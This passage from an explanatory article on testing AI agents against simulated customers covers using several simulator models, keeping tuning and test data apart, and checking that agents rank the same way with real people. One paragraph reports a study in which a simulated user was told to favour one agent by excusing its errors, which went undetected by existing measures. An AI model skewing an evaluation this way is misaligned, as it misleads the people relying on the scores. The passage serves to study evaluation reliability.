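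Running the same test with several simulator models takes little extra work, and the test should include a customer with no persona. When Lv and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, Claude Opus 4.6's score as an agent fell from 88.2% to 79.7%, but the ranking of the agents didn't change. Such agreement makes it less likely that a result depends on one simulator model's behavior, but it doesn't show that tests with real people would give the same result, since the models may share a fault, such as simulating customers who are too patient.

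Evaluators also need separate data for tuning and testing the simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller's test of PPol shows the risk of using the same data for both. They used PPol to tune personas on the test tasks, with the same 19 features of behaviour that one of their naturalness measures relies on. With Gemini, PPol's customers scored 0.89 on that measure, against 0.57 for CUE, but the agent's success rate with them was less than half the human rate. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a tuned simulator on both different people and different tasks. Changing only the people isn't enough, because the simulator could learn how customers behave in one particular task.

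The last check is whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated customers. A simulator would get the order of two agents right by chance half the time, and the order of four agents one time in 24. The evaluator therefore needs several agents whose scores differ by more than the noise.

This check can find faults that measures of resemblance miss. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* instructed a simulated user to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four existing sets of simulator measures detected the problem. The paper also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and the one that best reproduced the reference ranking of the agents wasn't the one that most resembled the users. CUE hasn't been tested this way yet, because all the human conversations in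 its main evaluation involved a single agent.
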